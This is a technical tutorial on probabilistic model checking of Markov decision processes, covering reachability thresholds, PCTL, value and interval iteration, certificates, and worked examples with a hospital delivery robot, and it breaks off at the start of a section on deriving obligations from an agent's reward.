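# Checking Probabilistic Obligations in Markov Decision Processes, and What the Results Say About an Agent's Goals

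## Markov decision processes, reachability and probability thresholds

A probabilistic obligation is a requirement that an agent bring about an outcome with at least a stated probability. A hospital might require a delivery robot to reach the right ward in at least 80% of its runs. A space agency might require a satellite to leave its working orbit at the end of its mission with probability at least 0.9. A single run cannot show whether an agent meets such a requirement, because the outcome depends partly on chance. Instead, we can build a mathematical model of the agent and its surroundings and use it to compute the probability. The usual model for an agent that chooses under uncertainty is a Markov decision process (MDP). The usual technique is probabilistic model checking, in which a program called a model checker takes the model and the requirement and returns either a yes or no answer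 or the probability itself.

Probabilistic model checking grew out of work in the 1980s on randomised algorithms, whose correctness was hard to establish, as Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker recount in *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025). Engineers have since applied it to wireless protocols, airbags, pacemakers and, increasingly, robots. Unlike simulation, which covers a sample of the behaviours a model allows, it covers all of them. However, Kwiatkowska and Parker note in *Automated Verification and Strategy Synthesis for Probabilistic Systems* that the guarantee holds only for the model and the property as written.

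A "yes" is evidence of how an agent chooses only if some other available choice would have failed. If every course of action open to the robot would have brought it to the ward in 80% of runs, its success rate is no evidence of how it chooses. A few definitions make this condition exact.

### The model

An MDP has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions and, for each action available in a state, a probability for each state that may come next. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial for the model checker Storm, adds an initial state and labels that mark the states a requirement can refer to, such as "ward" or "crash". The probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state and the action, not on how the agent got there. A modeller can still make the past matter by including it in the state, so that a robot with a half-empty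 battery is in a different state from the same robot in the same place with a full one.

Take a hospital robot that has to bring medicine to a ward. It starts at a junction, s0.

- At s0 it may go "short". It then reaches the ward with probability 0.7 and gets stuck with probability 0.3.
- At s0 it may instead go "long". It then gets to a side corridor, s1, with probability 0.8 and is still at s0 with probability 0.2.
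- At s1 it can only go on. It reaches the ward with probability 0.9 and gets stuck with probability 0.1.
- A run ends at the ward or when the robot is stuck.

The model gives probabilities for what happens after the robot goes "short", but not for the robot's choice of which way to go. Computer scientists call a choice left open like this nondeterminism. Kwiatkowska and Parker note that it can also stand for things nobody decides, such as the order in which components running in parallel take their turns. In the hospital it stands for the robot's own decisions.

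An MDP may also have rewards, which are numbers attached to states or actions that the agent collects. Costs work the same way, except that the agent tries to keep them low. Suppose each move costs the robot 1 until the run ends. Going "short" costs 1. Going "long" every time costs 2.25 on average, because the robot needs an average of 1.25 attempts to leave s0 and then one more move. Rewards don't affect how likely a given way of behaving is to end at the ward, but they help explain why an agent behaves one way rather than another.

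### Policies and reachability

A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. The literature also calls it a "strategy", "scheduler" or "adversary". A memoryless policy depends only on the current state. The hospital robot has only two memoryless policies that don't involve randomness, "always short" and "always long", because s0 is the only state where it has a choice. A policy can also use memory, as in "go long once, then go short if still at s0", or choose actions at random.

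Once a policy has fixed every choice in an MDP, only chance is left, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain. The reachability probability is the probability that a run of this chain ever enters the target set. For the ward, it is written P(F ward), with F for "eventually". This probability is undefined until a policy is fixed, as Makarova and Abbas point out in *Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025).

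Under "always short", P(F ward) is simply 0.7. Under "always long" the robot may find itself back at s0 several times, so call the unknown probability x. With probability 0.8 the robot gets to s1, and from there it reaches the ward with probability 0.9. With probability 0.2 it is back where it began, with the same chance x ahead of it. Hence

x = 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2x

which gives 0.8x = 0.72, and x = 0.9.

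Every policy reaches the ward with probability between 0.7 and 0.9. With probability 1, the robot eventually leaves s0, either by the short way, with a 0.7 chance of reaching the ward, or through s1, with a 0.9 chance. If w is the probability that it leaves through s1, then P(F ward) = 0.7 + 0.2w, even if the policy uses memory or randomness. The policy "long once, then short" has w = 0.8, so it reaches the ward with probability 0.86. A policy that chooses "long" with probability 5/9 each time the robot is at s0 has w = 0.5, so it reaches the ward with probability exactly 0.8.

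Pmin is the smallest reachability probability that any available policy gives, and Pmax is the largest. For the robot at s0, "always short" gives the minimum of 0.7 and "always long" gives the maximum of 0.9. Kwiatkowska and Parker explain that memoryless policies without randomisation are always enough to reach the optimum for plain reachability. With a deadline, they may not be enough, because the best action can depend on how many moves are left. If the robot must reach the ward within two moves, "always short" still gives 0.7 and "always long" drops to 0.72, but "long once, then short" gives 0.86. For larger models, a model checker solves the equations numerically, which introduces errors of its own.

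### Thresholds and where they come from

The formula P≥p[F g] is true at a state if an agent that starts there reaches g with probability at least p. The hospital's requirement is P≥0.8[F ward]. The formula belongs to probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994. They wanted to express requirements that combine a probability with a deadline, such as a 98% chance that a service follows a request within two seconds. They interpreted the logic over Markov chains, where there are no choices to make. In his lecture slides *Modeling and Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, Katoen credits the syntax for MDPs to Bianco and de Alfaro in 1995.

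F is a special case of a more general operator, "until". A run satisfies "a until b" if it reaches b and passes only through a-states on the way. F g is the case where any route to g is allowed. Makarova and Abbas give the example of an agent that must, with probability at least 0.5, reach a goal and avoid a pit. If the agent only has to avoid the pit until it reaches the goal, the path formula is "not pit, until goal".

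Makarova and Abbas concede that choosing a threshold of, say, 0.5 rather than 0.51 can look arbitrary. They reply that engineers often derive the threshold from the failure rates of components and from an assurance case, a documented argument about how much risk is acceptable in the intended use. Many technical standards for safety-critical systems are based on safety integrity levels, which specify acceptable probabilities or rates of failure.

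Civil aviation derived its limit on failure rates from past accidents. According to Vertical's *Understanding aircraft system safety assessments*, there were roughly four accidents per million hours of operation worldwide in the 1970s. If aircraft systems caused a tenth of those, that makes four per ten million hours, and the objective became fewer than one per ten million hours. The International Federation of Airworthiness then assumes that a large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, so each may occur at most once in a billion hours. The tenth and the hundred are both round-number assumptions, so the limit is less precise than "one in a billion" sounds. The US aviation regulator has assigned numerical probabilities to system failures since September 1982, but according to the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* it means them to supplement engineering judgement,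 not replace it. Turning a rate per hour into a threshold on reachability also requires choosing how long a run lasts. Over a ten-hour flight, one in a billion per hour comes to about one in a hundred million.

Some spaceflight requirements have the same form as the PCTL formula. NASA's *Process for Limiting Orbital Debris* requires projects to design the disposal of a spacecraft after its mission to succeed with a probability of at least 0.90. The government-wide rules that Bacon and Liou reprint in *The 2019 U.S. Government Orbital Debris Mitigation Standard Practices* set the same minimum, with a goal of 0.99 or better. NASA also requires the probability that a spacecraft collides with a large object to be less than 0.001. This limit is meant to keep the average probability that a working spacecraft hits a fragment from any one earlier collision below one in a million. NASA's analysts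 found that it does so for a 50 kg spacecraft in a circular orbit at 1,000 km.

An obligation of this kind is imposed, meaning that a designer or regulator sets it regardless of what the agent's reward favours. In the logic of obligation that Makarova and Abbas use, a derived obligation is whatever every reward-optimal action guarantees. A robot whose reward penalises each move, and which therefore goes "short", has a derived obligation to reach the ward with probability 0.7 but not with probability 0.8.

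### One formula, three questions

A person who asks whether P≥0.8[F ward] holds for the hospital robot may mean any of these:

- Does this policy pass? Compare the policy's own reachability probability with 0.8. "Always long" passes and "always short" fails.
- Does every policy pass? Compare Pmin with 0.8. The answer is no, since Pmin is 0.7.
- Does some policy pass? Compare Pmax with 0.8. The answer is yes, since Pmax is 0.9.

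In Katoen's slides, the PCTL probability operator covers every policy of an MDP, meaning every way of making its choices. Kwiatkowska and Parker call checking that every policy meets a requirement "verification". They call searching for some policy that meets it "strategy synthesis", because a positive answer comes with such a policy.

The right question depends on who makes the choices. An engineer who does not control them, or does not yet know how they will be made, needs every policy to pass. An engineer who is still designing the controller needs only one policy that passes. An attacker also needs only one, and Kwiatkowska and Parker mention researchers who used synthesis to generate PIN-guessing attacks on security hardware. A hospital that has bought a robot with its policy already installed wants to know whether that policy passes.

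The answers for three thresholds look like this:

| Threshold p | "Always short" (0.7) | "Always long" (0.9) | Every policy passes? | Some policy passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | pass | pass | yes | yes |
| 0.8 | fail | pass | no | yes |
| 0.95 | fail | fail | no | no |

Whatever the robot does, it passes at a threshold of 0.6 and fails at 0.95, so neither result is evidence about its choices. A threshold p is informative if Pmin < p ≤ Pmax, because some policies then pass and others fail. For the robot at s0, this means any p above 0.7, up to and including 0.9. The range excludes 0.7 but includes 0.9 because the formula requires a probability of "at least p". Every policy passes at exactly 0.7, while only a robot certain to leave through s1 passes at exactly 0.9.

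Even at an informative threshold, a pass narrows down the policy but doesn't identify it. Since P(F ward) = 0.7 + 0.2w, a pass at 0.8 means that the robot leaves through the side corridor in at least half of its runs. "Always long", "long once, then short" and the 5/9 coin all meet this condition.

Whether a threshold is informative also depends on the agent's state and the other actions available to it. At s1 the robot has only one action, so Pmin and Pmax are both 0.9 and no threshold is informative. If the robot had a third action at s0, "wait", which left it at s0, it could wait forever and never reach the ward. Pmin at s0 would then fall to 0, and the threshold of 0.6 would become informative. A robot that takes "short" would still pass, but its pass would rule out waiting forever. An analyst who leaves an available action out of the model can therefore calculate the robot's probability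 correctly and still misjudge what the pass shows.

Volk and colleagues computed probabilities for Orchard, a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. A die decides most of what happens, and the players choose a fruit only when it shows a basket. The policy with the best chance of winning (0.6314) picks all the cherries in time with probability 0.7726. A policy that aims at the cherries does so with probability 0.9121. If the requirement is to pick all the cherries in time with probability at least 0.85, the first policy fails. Since the second policy meets the requirement, the failure comes from the choice of policy rather than the die.

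The same game also shows how sensitive Pmax can be to the model's transition probabilities. Volk and colleagues let the probability of each face of the die vary from 5/36 to 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The best achievable chance of winning was then 0.4315 with the least favourable die and 0.7961 with the most favourable. They remark that this effect is much larger than that of the player's strategy. When a small error in the transition probabilities can change Pmax that much, a threshold that is informative in the model may not be informative in the real game.

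Regulators choose thresholds for reasons other than how informative the result will be. NASA applies its collision limit of 0.001 to all its missions because it prefers a common standard to requirements tailored to each one, even though a collision is much less likely in geosynchronous orbit than in low Earth orbit. A mission in geosynchronous orbit may pass under almost any design, in which case the result depends more on the orbit than on the designers' choices.

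### Avoiding an outcome

Many obligations are about keeping out of trouble. They need no new machinery, because every run either enters a bad state b at some point or never does, and under a given policy the two probabilities add up to 1. Avoiding b with probability at least p is therefore the same as reaching b with probability at most 1−p. In PCTL, with G for "always",

P≥p[G not b] is equivalent to P≤1−p[F b].

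A hospital that wants its robot to have at least a 0.8 probability of never getting stuck can check P≤0.2[F stuck]. "Always long" passes because it gets stuck with probability 0.1, while "always short" fails because it does so with probability 0.3. Similarly, the US debris rules require the risk of a human casualty from a re-entering spacecraft to be less than 1 in 10,000, so the probability of avoiding casualties must be greater than 0.9999.

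Restating a requirement to avoid b as a cap on the probability of reaching b swaps the roles of the maximum and minimum, because the policy most likely to avoid b is the one least likely to reach it. If Pmin and Pmax are the minimum and maximum probabilities of reaching b, every policy respects a cap q when Pmax ≤ q, and some policy does when Pmin ≤ q. Some policies therefore respect the cap while others violate it when Pmin ≤ q < Pmax. For getting stuck, this holds for caps from 0.1 up to, but not including, 0.3.

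In the original hospital model, every run ends in either "stuck" or the ward with probability 1, so the probability of avoiding "stuck" equals the probability of reaching the ward. This no longer holds once the "wait" action is added, because a robot that waits forever avoids getting stuck with probability 1 but delivers nothing. A specification that only lists things to avoid therefore usually also needs a lower bound on the probability of reaching the goal.

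### Negation when choices are open

In a Markov chain, "not P≤p[F g]" is equivalent to P>p[F g], because there is only one probability of reaching g, and if it is not at most p, it is greater than p. In an MDP, the equivalence fails on the every-policy reading, where P≤0.8[F ward] means that every policy reaches the ward with probability at most 0.8. That formula is false because "always long" reaches the ward with probability 0.9. But P>0.8[F ward] is also false, because "always short" reaches it with probability only 0.7. The negation of P≤0.8[F ward] means only that some policy reaches the ward with probability greater than 0.8.

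*Tableaux for Policy Synthesis for MDPs with PCTL\* Constraints* (2017), which deals with an extension of PCTL, warns that the rule for turning a negated bound into the opposite bound is sound for Markov chains but unusable in model checking where the formula implicitly covers all actions. For example, if a model checker returns "false" for P≤0.05[F collision] on an MDP of a vehicle, then some policy leads to a collision in more than 5% of runs. Whether the vehicle itself collides that often depends on the Markov chain that its own policy induces.

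One remedy is to specify in the formula whether it refers to every policy or some policy. *Statistically Model Checking PCTL Specifications on Markov Decision Processes via Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses separate probability operators for the minimum and maximum over policies. "Every policy reaches the ward with probability at least 0.8" becomes Pmin ≥ 0.8, and "some policy does" becomes Pmax ≥ 0.8. Each formula compares a single number with the threshold, so negating it reverses the comparison. For example, if Pmax is not at most 0.8, it is greater than 0.8.

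## How a model checker computes the probability and reaches a verdict

The hospital robot has only one real choice, so a few lines of algebra give its probabilities. The model of the Orchard game has 22,469 states, and a model of a warehouse robot can have millions, as Evangelidis, Vázquez and Gerasimou point out in *Accelerating Policy Synthesis in Large-Scale MDPs via Hierarchical Adaptive Refinement* (2026). Analysts use a model checker for models this large. Kwiatkowska and colleagues name PRISM, Storm and the Modest toolset as the mature general-purpose model checkers.

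These programs solve the same kind of equations as in the hospital example, but usually only approximately, because that is faster. They then compare the approximate probability with an exact threshold, so the verdict can be wrong even if the model is correct.

### Checking one policy

To check whether the robot's known policy meets P≥0.8[F ward], the model checker first builds the Markov chain that the policy induces. If the policy is memoryless and doesn't randomise, the checker keeps only the chosen action in each state. If the policy randomises, the checker averages the actions' transition probabilities, weighted by the probability of choosing each action. For example, a robot that goes "long" with probability 5/9 moves from s0 straight to the ward with probability 4/9 × 0.7, or about 0.31. If the policy has memory, the checker pairs each state with the contents of that memory, so "long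 once, then short" needs two copies of s0, one for before the first attempt and one for after it.

Next, the checker searches the chain's graph backwards from the target to find every state with a path to it. All other states have reachability probability 0. It then finds the states with probability 1, which are those from which a run can't reach a probability-0 state without passing through the target first. Under "always long", the ward has probability 1, "stuck" has probability 0, and s0 and s1 lie in between. Both steps depend only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, so they introduce no rounding error.

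For each remaining state, the model checker sets up a linear equation that makes the state's probability equal to the average of its possible next states' probabilities, weighted by how likely each next state is. Under "always long", the equations are x1 = 0.9 and x0 = 0.8x1 + 0.2x0, where x0 and x1 are the probabilities at s0 and s1. The second equation is the one from the hand calculation, so x0 is again 0.9 and the policy passes.

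Without the graph search, the equations might have more than one solution. If the robot waits forever at s0, the equation for s0 is x0 = x0, which any number satisfies. The search finds no path from s0 to the ward, so the checker sets x0 to 0. Once the checker has done this for every probability-0 state, the equations have exactly one solution.

### Checking all policies at once

To find out whether some policy passes, the checker needs Pmax. Let x(s) be the value of Pmax at state s. It is 1 at the target and 0 wherever no policy can reach the target. Everywhere else,

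x(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, t) · x(t)

where the sum runs over the possible next states t, and P(s, a, t) is the probability that action a leads from s to t. These are the Bellman equations for Pmax. For Pmin, "min" replaces "max", and the checker sets x(s) to 0 wherever at least one policy is certain to miss the target. In the hospital, x1 is 0.9 in both cases, and the equations for s0 are

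Pmax: x0 = max(0.7, 0.8x1 + 0.2x0), so x0 = 0.9

Pmin: x0 = min(0.7, 0.8x1 + 0.2x0), so x0 = 0.7

The "wait" action causes trouble here too, because it adds a third option to the equation for Pmax, which becomes x0 = max(0.7, 0.8x1 + 0.2x0, x0). The correct value of 0.9 still solves it, but so do 0.95 and 1, because waiting leaves any value unchanged. *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs* (Chatterjee, Quatmann et al., 2025) builds on a standard theorem that the reachability probabilities are the smallest numbers that satisfy the equations.

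Waiting can also cause the checker to return a bad policy. In the correct solution, "wait" and "long" both attain the maximum of 0.9, but a robot that always waits never delivers anything. To derive a policy from the solution, a checker must therefore choose actions that both attain the maximum and make progress towards the target.

Another way to get Pmax is linear programming, which minimises or maximises a sum under linear constraints. For the original hospital model, the program is: minimise x0 + x1 subject to

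x0 ≥ 0.7

x0 ≥ 0.8x1 + 0.2x0

x1 ≥ 0.9

There is one constraint for each action in each state. Any numbers that satisfy all the constraints are upper bounds on Pmax, and the smallest such numbers are Pmax itself. For Pmin, the inequalities are reversed and the program maximises the sum, but the checker must first set the value to 0 in every state where Pmin is 0. Without this step, the program would give 0.7 if the robot can wait, although Pmin is 0. Volk and colleagues wrote such a program for Orchard in a few dozen lines of Python, and its answer matched that of Storm's usual method to within one in a million.

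Both approaches look for the optimum among memoryless policies without randomisation. These are enough because reachability has no deadline. However the robot got to s0, it has the same actions with the same chances of success, so an action that is best on the first visit is also best on the tenth. Choosing at random doesn't help either, because it gives a weighted average of the actions' values, which can't exceed the largest or fall below the smallest.

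Trying every memoryless policy would take too long, since two actions in each of 20 states already give about a million policies. The linear program avoids this, and known algorithms solve it in polynomial time. For a PCTL formula with several parts, the running time is linear in the length of the formula and polynomial in the size of the MDP, according to Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker's *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021). The size of the MDP is often the main obstacle, because the number of states can grow exponentially with the number of components in the system.

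### Value iteration

In practice, most tools use value iteration. It starts with 1 for the target and 0 for every other state. In each round, it puts the current values into the right-hand side of the Bellman equations to get new ones. For Pmax in the original hospital model, the first two rounds at s0 give

max(0.7, 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0) = 0.7

max(0.7, 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.86

and the following rounds give 0.892, 0.8984 and 0.89968. From the first round on, each round reduces the distance to 0.9 to a fifth of what it was, because "long" leaves the robot at s0 with probability 0.2.

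After k rounds, the value is the best probability of reaching the ward within k moves. This is why 0.86, the best result for the two-move deadline, appears in round two. If the requirement has a deadline of k moves, the checker can stop after k rounds because the value is the answer. Without a deadline, it has to determine when the values are close enough.

Apart from rounding errors, these values never exceed Pmax, so once one of them reaches p, the checker has proved that some policy passes. With a threshold of 0.8, this happens in round two. But the checker can't use these values alone to prove that Pmax is below p. With a threshold of 0.95, the values never reach p, but the checker can't establish this from the values computed so far. It also needs an upper bound on Pmax that is below 0.95.

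For a cap on the probability of a bad outcome, such as P≤0.2[F stuck], lower bounds can refute the requirement but never prove it. If the checker stops too early, it may therefore reject a robot that reaches the ward often enough or, usually more dangerously, accept one that gets stuck too often.

### How the usual stopping rule fails

Value iteration usually stops when the values change by less than some small tolerance from one round to the next. Suppose a state loops back to itself with probability 0.999 and goes to the target or to failure with probability 0.0005 each. The target and failure are equally likely, so the true probability of reaching the target is 0.5. Value iteration starts at 0 and gets 0.0005 in the first round. If the tolerance is 0.001, the checker stops there and reports 0.0005. It then rejects P≥0.4, even though the property holds.

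After k rounds the value is 0.5 × (1 − 0.999^k), which takes 1,609 rounds to pass 0.4. With a tolerance of one in a million, the checker stops near 0.499, which is enough for this threshold, but the error is still about a thousand times the tolerance, and a slower loop would make it larger. If the checker instead measures the change relative to the current value, with a tolerance of 0.001, it stops near 0.25 and still rejects P≥0.4.

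Much of reinforcement learning avoids this problem by discounting, or giving less weight to later rewards. With a discount factor below 1, every round shrinks the remaining error by at least that factor, so the size of the last change bounds the error. Reachability has no discount, so a delivery after a hundred moves counts as much as a delivery after one.

Tools nevertheless used the simple rule for years. *The Revised Practitioner's Guide to MDP Model Checking Algorithms*, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (published in a journal in March 2026), credits Haddad and Monmege with discovering, in a 2014 paper, that the rule's results could be arbitrarily wrong. The guide extends an example from that paper to make it even harder. In the extended model, a run starts between two chains of n states, one leading to the target and the other to failure. The agent can try to step outwards, which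 sends it back to the start half the time, or it can jump to one of the two ends at random.

The agent's best policy is to step outwards in every state except the last one before failure, where it should jump. This policy reaches the target with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 for jumping at once. The worst policy reaches it with probability 1/3. For n = 20, ordinary value iteration gave 0.500 for Pmax and 0.247 for Pmin, both in Storm and in mcsta, the Modest toolset's checker for MDPs. A checker using these values would wrongly report that no policy meets a threshold of 0.6 and that some policy falls below a threshold of 0.3.

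### Bounds from both sides

Haddad and Monmege's solution was interval iteration, which runs value iteration twice, once from 0 and once from 1. The true value always lies between the two results, so the checker can stop when they are close enough or when both are on the same side of the threshold. For Pmax at s0, the bounds are:

| Round | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 1 |
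| 2 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.892 | 0.904 |
| 4 | 0.8984 | 0.9008 |

After two rounds, the lower bound proves that some policy meets a threshold of 0.8, and the upper bound proves that none meets 0.95. In the example with the slow loop, the bounds after one round are 0.0005 and 0.9995, so the checker doesn't yet give a verdict on a threshold of 0.4. It still needs 1,609 rounds to reach one, but it no longer gives a wrong answer in the meantime.

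If the robot can wait at s0, the upper bound stays at its starting value of 1 in every round, because waiting preserves any value. The state s0 together with the action "wait" is an end component, a part of the model in which the agent can stay forever and keep visiting every state in it. Before the iteration starts, the checker merges the states of each end component into one and keeps only the actions that lead out of it. In the hospital model, this only removes "wait". An agent that stays in a target-free end component forever never reaches the target, so removing that option doesn't change Pmax. The option does affect Pmin, but the graph search has already set the affected states to 0.

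Two later methods are designed to compute the upper bound faster. The method in *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) computes the probability of reaching the target within k steps and the probability that a run is still undecided after k steps. It uses the second probability to bound what the undecided runs can still contribute. In the slow loop, a run reaches the target in the first step with probability 0.0005 and is undecided with probability 0.999. All undecided runs are back in the same state, so the probability x of reaching the target satisfies x = 0.0005 + 0.999x, and the method finds x = 0.5 after one round.

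Hartmanns and Kaminski's *Optimistic Value Iteration* (2019) presents a method that guesses an upper bound and then tests it. It runs ordinary value iteration until the values seem to have converged, adds a small margin to them, and updates them once more. If none of the values goes up, they are valid upper bounds. In the slow loop, a guess y passes the test only if 0.999y + 0.0005 ≤ y, so y must be at least 0.5. A guess of 0.0015, based on stopping after the first round, fails, so the iteration continues with a smaller tolerance.

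What the checker has to prove depends on which of the three questions about P≥p[F g] it is answering:

| Question | What proves "yes" | What proves "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Does this policy pass? | A lower bound on its probability that is at least p | An upper bound on its probability that is below p |
| Does every policy pass? | A lower bound on Pmin that is at least p | One policy whose probability is below p |
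| Does some policy pass? | One policy whose probability is at least p | An upper bound on Pmax that is below p |

We can show that a threshold is informative with just two policies, one that passes and one that fails. For a threshold of 0.8, "always long" and "always short" are enough. To show that a threshold is not informative, we need a bound that covers every policy, and a numerical error in that bound can change what we conclude about the agent. In the two-chain model with n = 20, an analyst who believed that Pmax was 0.500 would regard a failure at a threshold of 0.6 as unavoidable, even though a policy exists that reaches the target with probability 2/3.

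In *Convex-Analytic View of Query Selection for Safety Verification of Markov Decision Processes*, Bao, Sakaue and Watanabe (2026) use both upper and lower bounds for a robot that can fail in several ways, such as colliding, falling or losing contact. The requirement limits these probabilities jointly and must hold for every policy. Their algorithm repeatedly calls Storm to compute bounds on a weighted sum of the failure probabilities. It returns "safe" only when the upper bounds rule out every forbidden combination, and "unsafe" only when a lower bound shows that some policy breaks the limit.

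### Policy iteration and exact arithmetic

Policy iteration starts with any policy, solves the linear equations for its Markov chain, and then switches to a better action wherever there is one. For the hospital robot, "always short" gives 0.7 at s0. Going "long" first would give 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.86, so the algorithm switches. "Always long" gives 0.9, and no action improves on it, so the algorithm stops. It always finishes because there are finitely many memoryless policies and each switch is an improvement, but the number of rounds can be exponential.

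This is exact only if each chain is solved exactly. Hartmanns and colleagues prove that a small error in solving the chains can lead to a large error in the result. In their example, the agent can choose between two actions. The first reaches the target with probability 0.1. The second ends the run with a small probability δ, at the target or in failure with equal chances, and otherwise returns the agent to where it was. Repeating the second action reaches the target with probability 0.5. But if the current policy is to take the first action, trying the second one once raises the probability by only 0.4δ. If the error in solving the chain is larger than this, the algorithm may detect no improvement and stop at 0.1.

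Linear programming has a similar weakness, because most solvers accept solutions that slightly violate the constraints. In the two-chain model, Storm's ordinary policy iteration was correct up to n = 20, and the ordinary linear-programming solvers were correct up to between n = 18 and n = 34, depending on the solver. Beyond that, most of them gave about 1/2 for both Pmin and Pmax. The true Pmin is 1/3, so a checker would wrongly confirm that every policy meets a threshold of 0.4. Tightening the tolerance from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁹ only raised the largest n that Gurobi and HiGHS solved correctly from 12 to 28.

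Exact arithmetic avoids these errors by representing every number as a fraction of two integers, so nothing needs rounding. But the fractions can become very long, which makes large models slow to solve.

### How the methods compare

Hartmanns and colleagues ran these methods on 80 varied benchmark problems, some about reachability and some about expected costs. They allowed 15 minutes per problem and counted an answer as wrong if it was off by more than one part in a thousand. Some of the results for Storm were:

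| Method | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration with the usual stopping rule | 74 | 5 | 1 |
| Interval iteration | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Optimistic value iteration | 77 | 0 | 3 |
| Policy iteration, exact arithmetic | 50 | 0 | 30 |
| Linear programming with Gurobi | 47 | 1 | 32 |
| Linear programming with SoPlex, exact arithmetic | 10 | 0 | 70 |

Ordinary value iteration was the fastest method overall, but interval and optimistic value iteration solved more problems and gave no wrong answers. Linear programming did badly, even though it is the only approach here guaranteed to run in polynomial time. The comparison is somewhat unfair to it, because the linear-programming runs left out the optional speed-ups, while the exact policy iteration in the table solved the model piece by piece. Without that speed-up, exact policy iteration solved only 27 problems, which was still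 more than policy iteration solved with one of the inexact equation solvers, possibly because rounding errors made the inexact version switch policies unnecessarily.

The ranking also depends on which problems are tested. Hartmanns and colleagues tested a separate set of 200 models from a program that monitors systems while they run. These models often return to their initial state, much like the two-chain model, and ordinary value iteration gave wrong results for many of them. Policy iteration and linear programming did clearly better. The researchers conclude that no single method is best but consider optimistic value iteration a sensible default.

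According to Quatmann and Katoen, PRISM and Storm both used value iteration by default in 2018. In 2026, Evangelidis and colleagues still described value iteration and its variants as the standard method. They also cited benchmarks in which PRISM and Storm ran out of time on large models. Their extension of PRISM divides the model into blocks, solves each with value iteration, and further divides only the blocks whose states have very different values. On models with up to a million states, it was up to twice as fast as the PRISM engine they compared it with.

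For a model of moderate size, the safer methods add little computing time. On Orchard, Volk and colleagues measured 0.015 seconds for value iteration, 0.018 for optimistic value iteration and 0.24 for policy iteration. The three results for the best chance of winning differed by less than one in a million, Storm's default precision. When they loosened the precision to 0.1, Storm returned 0.5815 instead of 0.6314. If the requirement were that some policy wins with probability at least 0.6, the looser setting would change the verdict from "yes" to "no".

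### Certificates

A method that is correct in theory can still give wrong answers because of a programming error. In mcsta, the three improved versions of value iteration each gave between 2 and 13 wrong answers on the 80 problems. Hartmanns and colleagues suspect that bugs in the code that merges end components are at least part of the cause.

One protection is a certificate, a set of numbers that comes with the result and lets a separate, much simpler program check it. For an upper bound on Pmax, Chatterjee and colleagues' certificate has one number for each state. The checking program updates these numbers once with the Bellman equations and confirms that none of them goes up. In the hospital example, suppose the certificate gives 0.92 for s0, 0.9 for s1, 1 for the ward and 0 for "stuck". One update lowers the number for s0 to 0.904 and leaves the others unchanged. This proves that no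 policy reaches the ward from s0 with probability above 0.92, so the checking program can rule out 0.95 without repeating the original computation.

Lower bounds are harder to certify. The certificate has to show that every state has an action that doesn't lower the value, and also that the target is a finite number of steps away using only such actions. If the robot can wait, a value of 0.99 at s0 meets the first condition even though Pmax is only 0.9. The certificate is still invalid, because the only action that doesn't lower the value is "wait", which never gets the robot to the ward. A value of 0.86 gives a valid certificate, because going "long" gives 0.892 and the ward is two steps away.

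Chatterjee and colleagues used Isabelle/HOL, a program for writing and checking mathematical proofs, to prove that valid certificates imply correct bounds and to produce a verified certificate checker. They also extended Storm to generate certificates, and checking these certificates helped them find bugs in the new code. Ordinary interval iteration often produced invalid certificates because of rounding. It produced valid ones more often when the program rounded lower bounds down and upper bounds up, and when it changed the values more gradually between iterations.

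They solved and certified 396 of 447 benchmark problems with either exact policy iteration or an improved version of interval iteration. Generating the certificate typically took up to twice as long as plain policy iteration, and 1.5 to 4 times as long as plain interval iteration. The verified program usually checked models with up to about a million states within 30 seconds. Certificate generation usually timed out on models with more than ten million states.

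The proof covers the step from the MDP to the probability. It doesn't cover the program that builds the MDP from the modeller's description.

### When the probability equals the threshold

Suppose the hospital asks whether some policy meets P≥0.9[F ward]. The answer is yes, because "always long" gives exactly 0.9. But in exact arithmetic, the lower bound of interval iteration approaches 0.9 without reaching it, and the upper bound never falls below 0.9. However narrow the interval becomes, it doesn't prove either answer. If the checker just compares the final lower bound with 0.9, it will usually answer "no", which is wrong. For P>0.9[F ward], "no" is the right answer, but the bounds are the same, so the checker can't use them to distinguish the two requirements.

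If all transition probabilities are fractions, Pmin and Pmax are fractions too, and policy iteration in exact arithmetic returns exactly 9/10. This number also works as a certificate, since one update leaves it unchanged and the ward is two steps away. The modeller has to enter the probabilities as fractions or exact decimals, because ordinary floating-point numbers can't represent 9/10 exactly. Thresholds of exactly 0 or 1 are easier to check, because the graph search finds the states with these probabilities without any arithmetic.

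A tie of this kind may matter in a puzzle or a protocol, where the probabilities are known exactly, but in most models of robots they are estimates. If the chance of getting through the side corridor were 0.899 instead of 0.9, "always long" would fail at 0.9, so we would learn little about the real robot from an exact verdict on the model. Reporting the probability and its bounds is more useful in such a case than reporting only "yes" or "no".

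## A grid world with a cliff: reading obligations off an agent's reward

So far, a hospital or a regulator has set the threshold, and the model checker has compared it with a probability. *Generating Deontic Obligations From Utility-Maximizing Systems* (Shea-Blymyer and Abbas, 2022) instead derives obligations from the reward of an agent trained by reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The agent's derived obligations are the requirements it must meet if it chooses its actions optimally.

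A reader can learn little from the reward, because it is only a list of numbers. Shea-Blymyer and Abbas give the example of a self-driving car whose reward permits it to put other people at risk to protect its passengers. If nobody knows about this permission, other drivers can't judge whether it is safe to drive near the car, and the designers can't tell whether the permission is intended or a side effect. A statement in a formal logic would make the permission explicit, and a program could check it.

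### Seeing to it that something happens

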